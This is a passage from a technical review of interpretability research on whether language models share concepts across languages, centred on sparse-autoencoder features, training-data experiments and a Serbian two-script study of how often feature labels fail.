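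The averaged activations came from translations of "attorney" in languages other than French, such as Spanish *abogado*, which does not mean "avocado". The average therefore did not include the avocado sense of *avocat*, and the other languages did not have to cancel it out. The translators of the word list had already chosen the sense, and the model only had to preserve it. The same probably applies to *mañana*, since French has separate words for "tomorrow" (*demain*) and "morning" (*matin*).

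This is less impressive than a model separating the senses by itself, but it could still help with labelling. Suppose an explainer can't determine which sense of *avocat* a feature fires on. Translated passages would show whether the feature also fires on *abogado* or on *aguacate*, the Spanish for "avocado". If it fires on *abogado* but not on *aguacate*, the label should be "attorney".

The two meanings of *avocat* are unrelated, so there is no semantic reason to expect one feature to cover both. The senses of *mañana*, however, are related, rather like the hand and arm senses of Vietnamese *tay*, and a single feature could plausibly cover them. Averaging over languages that separate these senses would hide such a feature.

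French *femme* creates a different problem, because it means both "woman" and "wife". The word list pairs it with "wife", so the automatic scoring counted "woman" as a mistake, even though it is a good translation of the word on its own. The boundary problem here is in the test set, which allows only one English translation of *femme*.

Körner and colleagues describe *pécheur* as another word with several meanings, because the model translated it as "fisherman" and the list gave "sinner". But the French for "fisherman" is *pêcheur*, with a different accent, so this looks like a real mistake by the model.

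Cases like *femme* can make averaging look more helpful than it is. If averaged activations changed the answer from "woman" to "wife", measured accuracy would rise even though both translations are acceptable. Körner and colleagues conclude that some apparent gains come from such changes rather than from better translation. This may also explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, although they used picturable words and longer lists of accepted answers, which should have reduced the problem.

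Körner and colleagues tried lengthening their lists with synonyms from BabelNet, the multilingual dictionary that Dumas and colleagues had used, but it supplied too many. For "acid", it included many street names for LSD. They decided to have people check the answers instead.

### What averaging removes

Averaging favours the sense that most languages share, and this is a serious drawback for anyone looking for unusual boundaries. Suppose the activation for Vietnamese *tay* is half "hand" and half "arm", while four other languages have a word that means only "hand". The average over all five is then

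"hand": (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.9

"arm": (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.1

The result is very close to the English word "hand", and the Vietnamese boundary has almost disappeared. With four more languages like Vietnamese in place of the others, both figures would be 0.5, so the result depends on which languages the researchers include. Averaging "blue", French *bleu*, German *blau* and Russian *siniy* (dark blue) would also produce something close to "blue".

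Averaging also worked less well for rare words. When Körner and colleagues translated the least common concepts from French and Spanish, the averaged activations led to more wrong answers than ordinary translation. The researchers suggest that the model represents these concepts less consistently across languages. This is a problem because words without an exact equivalent in other languages may often be rare too.

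For labelling, comparing the languages would probably work better than averaging them. Researchers could record where a feature fires in Vietnamese, English and Russian separately, then look for differences. A feature that fires on both hands and arms in every language would cover the same range as *tay*, which averaging over words for "hand" could not show.

The dominant sense of a word may also come from English. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) tested whether models give words in other languages the meanings of their English translations. French *cravate* means a necktie, but one model used it for something that pulls a horse's saddle, as if it had the wider range of meanings that "tie" has in English.

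They chose 100 English words with many meanings, translated each into nine languages, and asked 16 models for five meanings of every translated word. Another model then compared the answers with dictionary entries. On average, it rejected between 20% (Apertus 70B) and 41% (Llama 3.1 8B) of each model's meanings. English dictionaries supported about 70% of the rejected meanings.

This is good evidence that English meanings spread to other languages' words. But the rates probably exaggerate how often this happens in normal use, because the models had to give five meanings even when a word had fewer. The judging model also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time. The experiment tested the models' output, so it can't show whether the English meanings were already in shared features or entered later, as the models generated their answers.

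In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) applied a stricter form of averaging to features. They took short descriptions of concepts such as "Author" from formal vocabularies about academic conferences and translated them automatically into French and Chinese. They ran each version through Gemma 2 2B, kept only the features that were active in both English and the translation, and averaged their strengths.

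They then checked whether concepts that experts had matched across vocabularies also had similar features. These are the correlations between the experts' matches and the similarity of the features, averaged over the model's layers:

| Features used | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Shared by English and French | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Shared by English and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.35 |

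Keeping only shared features helped in every case, though hardly at all for the long descriptions with French. The test had only 174 matched pairs and did not include a comparison with two English versions of the same description. That comparison would have shown whether the second language mattered or whether any rewording would have removed the same irrelevant features.

The labels of the remaining features are puzzling. In one example, the long description of "Author" activated 11 features in English and 8 in Chinese, with 3 in common, an overlap of 3/16 or about 0.19. The existing English labels for those three features mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that none has an obvious connection with authors. The labels could be wrong, or the features could respond to the descriptions' repetitive format, which survived translation.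 Testing the features on ordinary sentences about authors in both languages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

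## Training experiments on the role of English

Most of the models in these experiments were trained on more English than any other language, so their shared features could be English concepts applied to other languages. Researchers have tested this by changing the training text, tracking models during training, and comparing models each trained on a single language.

### Models with more or less English

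Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally, so each made up between 2.5% and 20%. They also trained a model on only the four other languages. The main models had 12 layers, and all of them used a token vocabulary built from equal amounts of text in the five languages.

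To find features, they used cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of each layer's MLP instead of rebuilding the activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which makes it easier to trace how features affect each other.

Each feature received a score for how evenly its activity was spread across languages. The score is the entropy that SAE-LAPE uses, rescaled to run from 0 for a feature that fires on only one language to 1 for a feature that fires equally on all five.

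For every mixture, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell near the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that shared features don't require English. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a fundamental property of the architecture, which seems premature because they trained only one model without English and their four-layer models did not show the pattern.

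The average also gives more weight to features that fire often. A feature active on 10% of tokens counts 1,000 times as much as one active on 0.01%, so the result mostly reflects common features and could stay the same even if a rarer feature, such as one for "blue", changed.

Attribution graphs provide some evidence about concepts. When the next word was a content word, as in a sentence listing the four seasons, the graphs for every training mixture had groups of shared features in the middle layers. When the next word was a preposition, the features were mostly specific to one language.

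The training mixture did affect how well the model could use a shared concept in a given language. The model trained on 90% English gave the wrong answer when asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and its graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. The group appeared in the Arabic graph once the English share was down to 50%. Activating these features in the 90% English model, while suppressing others that copied "men" from the question, produced the right answer.

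Harrasse and colleagues grouped the features by hand, relying partly on automatic descriptions of them. Two features with slightly different ranges could be in the same group because their descriptions were similar, and changing "men" to "women" wouldn't reveal the difference.

They also found a few features in the last layers that largely determine the output language. Some of these fire on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the right word in the new language much more probable, but the model usually didn't output it without further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features, which fits Anthropic's suggestion that English is a default output.

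Another of their results seems to favour English but is hard to interpret. They report that the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English by about 77% when English is 20% of the training text and 84% when it is 90%. But by their definition, at least half the passages that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language, so a feature could be specific to both French and English only if exactly half its passages were in each. The overlap should therefore be close to zero, so these figures can't measure what the definition describes.

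### Models centred on Japanese

If English words appear in the middle layers of Llama 2 because of its training text, other words should appear in models trained on other text. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this by applying the logit lens to three models with 13 billion parameters each:

| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Middle-layer words on Japanese tasks |
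|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (Llama 2 with further training) | 10% of the further training | 90% of the further training | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | Mostly Japanese |

When the models translated French *musique* into Japanese, for example, Llama 2 went through English, while LLM-jp relied mainly on Japanese.

The language that LLM-jp's middle layers favoured also depended on the output language. Japanese words were more probable than English ones when the model wrote Chinese, but less probable when it wrote French. Swallow was less consistent. In translation, its middle layers favoured Japanese more when the output was French than when it was Chinese, and the researchers could not explain why.

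A follow-up, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), added models specialized in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained from the start on a mixture of English and another language mostly showed words in the other language. Most of the models that began as English-centred still showed mainly English words, even after extensive further training. The French results are less clear because some of the English test words are also French words.

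So the language that appears in the middle layers depends heavily on the training text. *I play of the cello* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider literature as evidence that shared representations may lean towards English or another overrepresented language.

But the language of a word doesn't determine what the concept behind it covers. Japanese has separate words for cold water (*mizu*) and hot water (*yu*). If the lens showed *mizu* in LLM-jp where it showed "water" in Llama 2, the feature might still fire on hot water in both models. The 166 test items, which include "principle", couldn't have revealed a difference like this, because the researchers started from Japanese and Chinese words with the same meaning and translated them into English and French.

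The 2025 study did find a difference in content. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese". The training text evidently affects which country a model assumes, but this result doesn't show that the text changes what the model counts as a country or a language.

### How neurons become shared during training

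Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied when shared concepts appear during training. They used checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and examined single neurons instead of SAE features. They hypothesized that a model with limited capacity would first store "house", *casa* and *Haus* separately, then merge them to save space.

For each of 200 word senses, such as the one for "earthquake", the researchers collected a set of English Wikipedia sentences that contained the sense and a set that did not. They then used a translation model to translate both sets into the other languages. For each sense and language, they ranked neurons by how well their activity separated the two sets and kept the top 500.

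By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, or roughly 83 out of 500 (a Jaccard overlap of 83/917 ≈ 0.09). Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, since a model of this size has around 100,000 such neurons. The sharing was concentrated in the middle layers and was much weaker early in training.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers then set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values on sentences containing it, and let the model write with no prompt except a beginning-of-text marker. After 10,000 training steps, the earthquake neurons found from Spanish text led the smaller BLOOM model to write in Spanish about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, neurons found in the same way led it to write in English, with one text beginning "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday". Across all 200 concepts, neurons found from Spanish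 mostly produced English by this point, and those found from Swahili never produced Swahili.

This shows that the neurons were no longer tied to Spanish, but not that they had become tied to English. The prompt didn't specify a language, so the model may have used a default one, with the neurons supplying only the topic. The texts were also more reliably on topic than well written; one sample about joy begins "The queer, introvert, positive and wonderful ever."

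Riemenschneider and Frank took their concepts from WordNet, an English dictionary database, so their test uses English categories. The Spanish word *reloj* covers both clocks and watches. A neuron that responded to both could still score very well as a detector of the English sense "clock", because few of the sentences without clocks would be about watches. It would then count as a shared neuron for "clock", even though it matched *reloj* more closely. Körner and colleagues, who followed EuroLLM through training, also started from a list of concepts with fixed translations.

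### Models that learned only one language

A multilingual model might share concepts across languages only because all its languages have to use the same network. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Goldfish, a family of small single-language models covering 350 languages. It mainly compared nine of these models, which had no training text, vocabulary or parameters in common.

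Features in separate models can't be matched by position, so the researchers compared how each model arranges the same sentences. They gave each model its own language's version and calculated how similar its vectors were for every pair of sentences. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well two such tables of similarities agree:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Here *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of sentences *i* and *j* in one model and *L*ᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other, both after centring. A value of 1 means the tables are the same apart from scale.

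On one set of translated sentences, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78, but it fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. CKA was higher between similar languages and between models with more training text. Between the Chinese and Arabic models it was still 0.64, although neither had learned much English. For individual words matched across translations, CKA averaged 0.38, compared with 0.03 for shuffled sentences.

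This is stronger evidence than the result from the model trained without English, because English could hardly have linked Chinese and Arabic. It also suggests that at least some of the shared structure comes from the text and the world it describes, rather than from putting several languages into one network.

CKA is only a correlation, so the researchers also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They used translated sentences to find a rotation that lines up the English model's activations with those of, say, the German model. They then transferred facts about capitals:

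1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its activations on "France".
2. The German model reads the same sentence in German about a different country.
3. The researchers replace the German model's activations on that country's name with the rotated English ones.
4. They check whether "Paris" becomes more probable as the German model's answer.

The rotated activations succeeded in 85% of cases for German, and in 66–85% across the five languages tested. Activations from the receiving model itself, which need no rotation, succeeded in 76–98% of cases, and random ones in about half. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's answer, but they count any increase in the probability of "Paris", however small, as a success. They also chose the layer at which to start replacing activations separately for each language, partly based on how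 well the rotated activations worked there.

The correlational and causal tests therefore agree, as long as the activations are rotated first. Without rotation, the success rate fell clearly below 50%. This conflicts with an earlier study of Goldfish, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which reports successful transfers without any learned mapping. The later result is more plausible, because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same directions for the same concepts.

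The rotation leaves a lot unexplained. In one of the middle layers, the difference between the rotated English activations and the real ones was 79–93% as large as the real activations. Zhou and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because most of the difference is in directions the receiving model barely uses. That may be right for capitals, but the distinction between light and dark blue affects few sentences, so it would account for little of the overall variation and the rotation could easily miss it.

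Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed training SAEs on separate monolingual models and matching their features by when they activate. This would come closer to testing where each language draws the boundaries between concepts, since it could show whether a Russian model has one feature for blue or two.

### Does the training mix change boundaries?

Shared concepts can form without English, but their boundaries can still depend on the training languages. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese might learn one shared feature for blue, while a model trained on Russian and Ukrainian might learn two.

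The experiments so far strongly support the claim that shared concepts can form without English, but they don't test whether those concepts' boundaries stay the same without it. They mostly use concepts that languages name in similar ways, such as seasons and capitals, or categories taken from English.

Harrasse and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They further trained one of their models on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The features that changed direction most were in the last layers, so the extra training seems to have affected the output more than the shared concepts. However, a feature's boundary can move a little while its direction stays almost the same, and further training may change less than training from scratch.

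The closest test comes from Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, to see whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to red in a model also trained on Chinese than in one trained only on English.

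The researchers first used 3,000 other English words to line up each pair of models. For each contrast, they then calculated the average distance between the two models' positions for the same concept:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*_w − *b*_w|

Here *a*_w and *b*_w are the positions of concept *w* in the two models, and *n* is the number of concepts. Two English-only models also differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average *D* between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. If *D* is 0.9 between a bilingual model and an English-only model, and averages 0.7 between English-only models, the excess is 0.2.

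The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, and on average it was largest in the middle layers, where shared features are also most common. The median excess was 0.16–0.18 when both models had trained on the same amount of English, and 0.32–0.53 when they had trained for the same number of steps.

This makes it less likely that concepts stay fixed whatever the training languages, but the controls leave some doubt. The bilingual model had trained for twice as long when the amount of English was equal, and the English-only model had seen twice as much English when the training time was equal. Because the models differed in both comparisons, neither imbalance alone can explain both results, but each could still explain the result of the comparison it affected. Training some models on English plus scrambled text would help show whether the second language itself matters.

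Mukherjee and colleagues measured the positions of concepts, not the boundaries of features. The position of "wedding dress" could move towards red while the model still classified the same garments as wedding dresses. They also didn't choose concepts that the second language divides differently from English. The experiment with simulated networks modelled on Russian and English speakers did test such a case, but those networks were built to imitate the brain and are very different from language models.

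The bilingual models could allow a more direct test, because the eight languages include Ukrainian, which has two basic words for blue, and German, which has one. If vocabulary affects boundaries, "light blue" and "dark blue" should be further apart in the English–Ukrainian models than in the English–German ones, and this difference should be larger than the variation between models trained on the same languages. SAEs trained on both kinds of model could show whether a single feature still covers both blues.

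## Testing English labels on the same sentences in other languages

Karne checked whether features with English topic labels fire on those topics in other languages by giving a model the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and recording which features fired on each version. This is easier to check than whether a feature follows the boundary of an English word or a Russian one, which is hard to test.

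### One language, two scripts

Serbs write their language in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. "Political leaders", for example, is политички лидери in Cyrillic and *politički lideri* in Latin script. A simple program can convert one into the other without changing the words, the grammar or the meaning. If a feature fires on a sentence in one script but not in the other, the meaning can't be the reason. (Going from Latin to Cyrillic sometimes takes a little knowledge of Serbian, because *nj* can stand for one Cyrillic letter or two. Karne went from Cyrillic to Latin, which avoids the problem.)

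Verma and colleagues had already compared scripts by rewriting Hindi and other languages in Latin letters. Karne objects that models rarely see text like that, so the rewriting changes both the script and how natural the text is. Serbian, by contrast, is commonly written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

The 300 sentences come from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and cover news, instructional writing and travel. Each sentence has four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version has an original, a paraphrase and a random partner, which is an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. This makes 3,600 texts (300 × 4 × 3).

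Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, and corrected those that didn't. They left 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones. The weaker Serbian translations probably matter little, since the main Serbian results use the professional translations and the paraphrases gave similar results.

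The main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and publicly available SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training these SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training text, so they should be less skewed towards English than SAEs trained on the Pile. Karne used SAEs with 16,384 features and recorded which features were active at the last token of each text.

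### How much the versions share

These are the average overlaps (Jaccard index) across all the layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
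| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At one of the middle layers, a text activated about 22 features on average. If two texts activate 22 features each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means they share about 5. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which would be 16 shared features if each text activated 22.

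This is strong evidence for shared features, because the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share almost nothing except their meaning. Karne found the same ordering with a dictionary of 262,000 features, and a broadly similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

The overlap of 0.73 between scripts is much higher than in Verma and colleagues' result, where text in its usual script and in Latin letters typically shared less than 0.3. Both results can be right, because Verma and colleagues counted only features associated with particular languages, which are the most likely to depend on spelling, while Karne counted every active feature. The model also matters, since the overlap between the Serbian scripts was only 0.48 in Llama.

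Karne's method uses the features active on the last token of each sentence, which limits what these figures can show about individual words. That token is usually a full stop, so the method picks up whatever the model still represents after reading the rest of the sentence, often the topic. A feature for "blue" might be active on the word itself but not at the end of the sentence, in which case the comparison would miss it. Karne also tried averaging over all the tokens, but then related sentences were no longer clearly distinct from unrelated ones.

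### The miss rate

The second half of the study looks at individual features and their labels:

1. Find a feature that fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence.
2. Look up its English label on Neuronpedia.
3. Have a language model read the label, and discard the feature if the label is about spelling, a script or a language instead of a topic.
4. Check whether the feature also fires on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions.

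Each feature that passes the first three steps forms a pair with the sentence it fired on. If *P* is the set of pairs at a layer, and *s*_c is version *c* of sentence *s*, the miss rate for that version is

MR(*c*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1[*i* ∉ *F*(*s*_c)]

where the sum runs over all pairs (*i*, *s*) in *P*. *F*(*s*_c) is again the set of features active on the text, and the bracket counts 1 if feature *i* is missing from it and 0 if it isn't. So the miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature fails to fire.

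One feature at layer 53 has the label "political leaders". One of the sentences begins "Hu encouraged developing countries to avoid the old path", presumably about Hu Jintao, China's former president. The feature fired on this sentence in English and in Russian, so the feature and sentence entered the pool as a pair. It also fired on the Serbian version in Latin letters, but not on the same Serbian words in Cyrillic, so the pair counts as a miss only for Serbian Cyrillic. Of the 1,392 such pairs in the pool at this layer, about 356 were misses in Latin letters and about 482 were misses in Cyrillic.

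These are the miss rates at the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, whether Serbian was written in Cyrillic or Latin script made no measurable difference. By layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as the Latin text (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

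The gap in miss rate between English and Serbian (averaged over the two scripts) grew from 6 to 23 percentage points across these layers. Nearly half of that growth came from English, where the miss rate halved. Within Serbian, the miss rate clearly rose only in Cyrillic. In Latin script it rose by 5 points, and the confidence intervals for the first and last layers overlap considerably.

Karne's headline result is that features miss Serbian up to four times as often as they miss rewordings in English (30.1% against 7.3%). They miss Serbian only about twice as often as Russian. The selection method also lowers the miss rates for English and Russian, because every feature in the pool had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English and Russian test texts are rewordings of those sentences, whereas the features were not selected for firing on Serbian. Karne acknowledges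 this and treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

An easy check would be to select features that fire on the Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions instead, then count how often they fail to fire on the English version. If English still did best, the selection method could not fully explain its advantage.

Even the difference between English and Russian is hard to interpret, because the two Russian texts may differ more in wording than the two English ones do. A professional translator wrote the Russian original, while the Russian paraphrase was translated from the English paraphrase.

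Karne used neither Serbian script to select features, so the comparison between them has none of these problems and is the most reliable result in the study.

These features missed some matching sentences, but they rarely fired on unrelated ones. In the worst case, Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53, they fired on 65% of the matching sentences and on less than 4% of randomly paired sentences in the same script. So even there, a feature labelled "political leaders" is much closer to a shared feature than to an English one.

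### Smaller and larger models

Karne repeated the test on two smaller Gemma 3 models. These are the miss rates about 85% of the way through each model, using labels by Gemini Flash Lite:

| Model | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

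The four versions rank in the same order in every model, but larger models missed Serbian less often. The figures for the smallest model are imprecise (the interval for Cyrillic runs from 44% to 74%), though the trend fits Anthropic's finding that a larger model shared more features between languages. Today's leading models are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters, so they may have less of this problem.

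No published study appears to have repeated the miss-rate test on other languages or on models outside the Gemma 3 family. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) comes closest, applying the same idea on a smaller scale. It used 30 sentences in English and the two Serbian scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence.

### How much of this is about labels?

The wording of the labels hardly affects the miss rate. Karne uses the labels to decide which features to discard, and after that the rate depends only on when the remaining features fire. If the feature labelled "political leaders" were labelled "heads of state" instead, its misses would be the same.

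So it isn't surprising that two labelling models gave the same pattern. Features at layer 53 missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin with labels by Claude Sonnet, and 1.36 times as often with labels by Gemini Flash Lite. Keeping every feature, whatever its label, also made little difference. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the filter, but it doesn't show which labeller describes features better.

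Someone who sees the label "political leaders" on Neuronpedia would expect the feature to fire on political leaders in any language the model understands, and the label includes no warning that it might not.

But this expectation makes sense only if the sentence contains the labelled concept, and often it didn't. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 55 of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 35 of the 60 sentences contained the concept even partly. In the other 25, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that its label didn't fit. Among Karne's published examples, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, and one labelled "news and politics" fired on a sentence about suspected cases of bird flu.

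In cases like these, the label was already wrong for the English sentence. A reader who trusted it would have correctly expected the feature not to activate in Serbian.

How far this changes the miss rate depends on the sentences that the features didn't miss, which Karne did not check. Suppose the concept was present in 58% of the misses but 80% of the hits. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic among sentences that contain the concept would then be about 28% instead of 35%:

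(0.346 × 0.58) / (0.346 × 0.58 + 0.654 × 0.80) ≈ 0.28

If the concept were equally common in both groups, the figure would stay at 35%. These judgements are only a rough guide, because a single person made them and could see which script each feature had missed.

Other research has also found labels that fail in English. *SAEExplainer* examined a feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to third-person singular verbs. Text written from that description did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. A label like that would do badly in Karne's test, but the language of the sentences would not be the main reason.

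### Why Serbian Cyrillic does worst

Karne favours the explanation that features work best on the kinds of text a model has seen most. English makes up 40–45% of recent web crawls. Common Crawl, a web archive that is a standard source of training text, is about 6.1% Russian and 0.2% Serbian. Karne cites an estimate that 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, so Serbian Cyrillic would make up about 0.06% of the crawl, a hundredth of Russian's share. Miss rates rise as the share of text falls.

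*One Language, Two Scripts* instead assumes that Serbs use the two scripts about equally, and that any large body of training text will therefore contain the same concepts in both. If that were true of Gemma's training text, the amount of text in each script could not explain the gap. But everyday use includes school, paperwork and road signs, little of which ends up on the web. The 70:30 estimate may also understate the difference. Croatian and Bosnian are very close to Serbian and are mostly written in Latin letters, so a model will have seen a great deal of text that looks like Serbian in Latin script but is Croatian or Bosnian.

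This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody outside Google knows how much text in each script Gemma 3 was trained on. The four versions fall in the expected order, but this is weak evidence because the method favours two of them. Training small models on different amounts of Serbian Cyrillic, as Harrasse and colleagues did with English, would test the explanation properly.

Tokenization gives the same order. Gemma splits English into 1.24 tokens per word, Russian into 1.88, Serbian Latin into 1.98 and Serbian Cyrillic into 2.26. Karne tested whether sentences with more extra tokens in Cyrillic had less overlap between the scripts, and found a very weak relationship (a correlation of −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation). However, Karne averaged overlap over all the layers and did not look at misses at layer 53, where the gap between the scripts is largest, so tokenization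 could matter more there. Tokenization is also not a completely separate explanation, because tokenizers tend to use more pieces for text that was rare in the data used to build them.

Names are a less likely cause. Karne sorted the sentences by topic, and Cyrillic did worse than Latin in every group, including science and technology, which has relatively few names.

#### Do later layers specialize?

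The amount of training text doesn't by itself explain why the gap grows towards the end of the model. Karne speculates that later layers specialize in producing particular forms of text and favour the common ones. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) offers some support for this, since scripts for Hindi and Arabic became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B and two Aya models.

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) found the opposite trend in an earlier study, *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took the English phrases that most strongly activate features of Gemma 2 2B and machine-translated them into nine languages. At layer 6, feature activations were 26% weaker in the languages with less training text (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam) than in those with more. At layer 25, near the end of the model, they were only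 20% weaker.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say which trend is more typical. Sin and colleagues used an older, smaller model, different languages and machine translation, and they measured how strongly features fired rather than whether they fired. Karne's trend does, however, appear in three sizes of Gemma 3.

#### Weaker features and more general ones

The difference between how strongly a feature activates and whether it fires may matter, because each feature in these SAEs has its own threshold, and the SAE sets any activation below it to zero. At layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so it would have to weaken by 40% before it counted as a miss. About 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so a much smaller drop would set them to zero.

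If Serbian Cyrillic weakened every feature somewhat, the strong ones would still fire, but those normally only just above the threshold would not. The miss rate would then include features that had only weakened as complete failures. Karne's released data and the public SAEs should be enough to check this by recording the activations before the threshold is applied.

Karne raises another possibility, that a more general feature fires in place of the specific one. The feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic about a visually impaired Polish skier. If a feature for sport fired instead, the model kept most of the meaning and lost some detail. That would resemble the mistakes, such as "drink" for "liquor", that Körner and colleagues found when they translated from averaged activations.

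The feature that fires instead could also be a narrower one. A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several finer ones in a larger dictionary, which McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem. A dictionary of 262,000 features might have one for political leaders in most languages and another for political leaders in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne did not check which features fired instead, and reported miss rates only for the smaller dictionary.

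### Boundaries of script and boundaries of meaning

If a feature fires on *politički lideri* but not on политички лидери, the same Serbian phrase in Cyrillic, the label "political leaders" leaves out the effect of script. Translating the label into Serbian wouldn't help, because the phrase means the same thing in both scripts. An English label could include the difference, for example "political leaders, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic". So of the three hypotheses about wrong labels, this result fits best with the one in which the explainer's examples don't show where the feature stops firing.

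The study doesn't test distinctions that only some languages make, such as the one in Russian between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). Karne did not select sentences for these distinctions, and all the labels are in English. Two parts of the method would also hide such distinctions.

The first step of Karne's method keeps only features that fire on both English and Russian text. A feature for a distinction that Russian speakers have to make and English speakers usually don't might fire only on the Russian text, in which case the method would drop it before the test.

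The miss rate also counts only the times a feature fails to fire, so it can show that a label is too broad but not that it is too narrow. A feature that fires on mentions of both arms and hands, the two meanings of Russian and Serbian *ruka*, could be labelled "hand" and still have a miss rate of zero.

The test also doesn't show whether a miss changes what the model does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied features for translation that recur across languages in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Of the 22 features that passed a strict screen for inclusion, only one had robust effects on the model's output. So a feature's absence in Serbian Cyrillic might not affect the output.

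It could still matter to people who use the feature as a detector. Karne gives the hypothetical example of an auditor who relies on a deception feature that works well in English and poorly in Serbian Cyrillic. None of the published cases involve deception, but such an auditor would only need to know whether the feature fires, and a miss rate of 35% would be a serious weakness.

### Better examples or a warning

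Karne proposes two remedies but tests neither. Labelling pipelines could take their examples from several languages, or flag features that fire inconsistently on equivalent texts.

Using examples from several languages is easy, and researchers have already done it for language-specific features. A pipeline would need a fixed number of passages for each language, ideally translations of the same text, because just adding more languages to the sample could leave too few passages in some of them. For example, one Neuronpedia page draws on 16,384 passages. If these matched Common Crawl's proportions, about 34 would be in Serbian, perhaps 10 of those in Cyrillic, and most features would not fire on any of them. Pipelines that pick the strongest examples would also tend to leave out Serbian if features activate more weakly on it.

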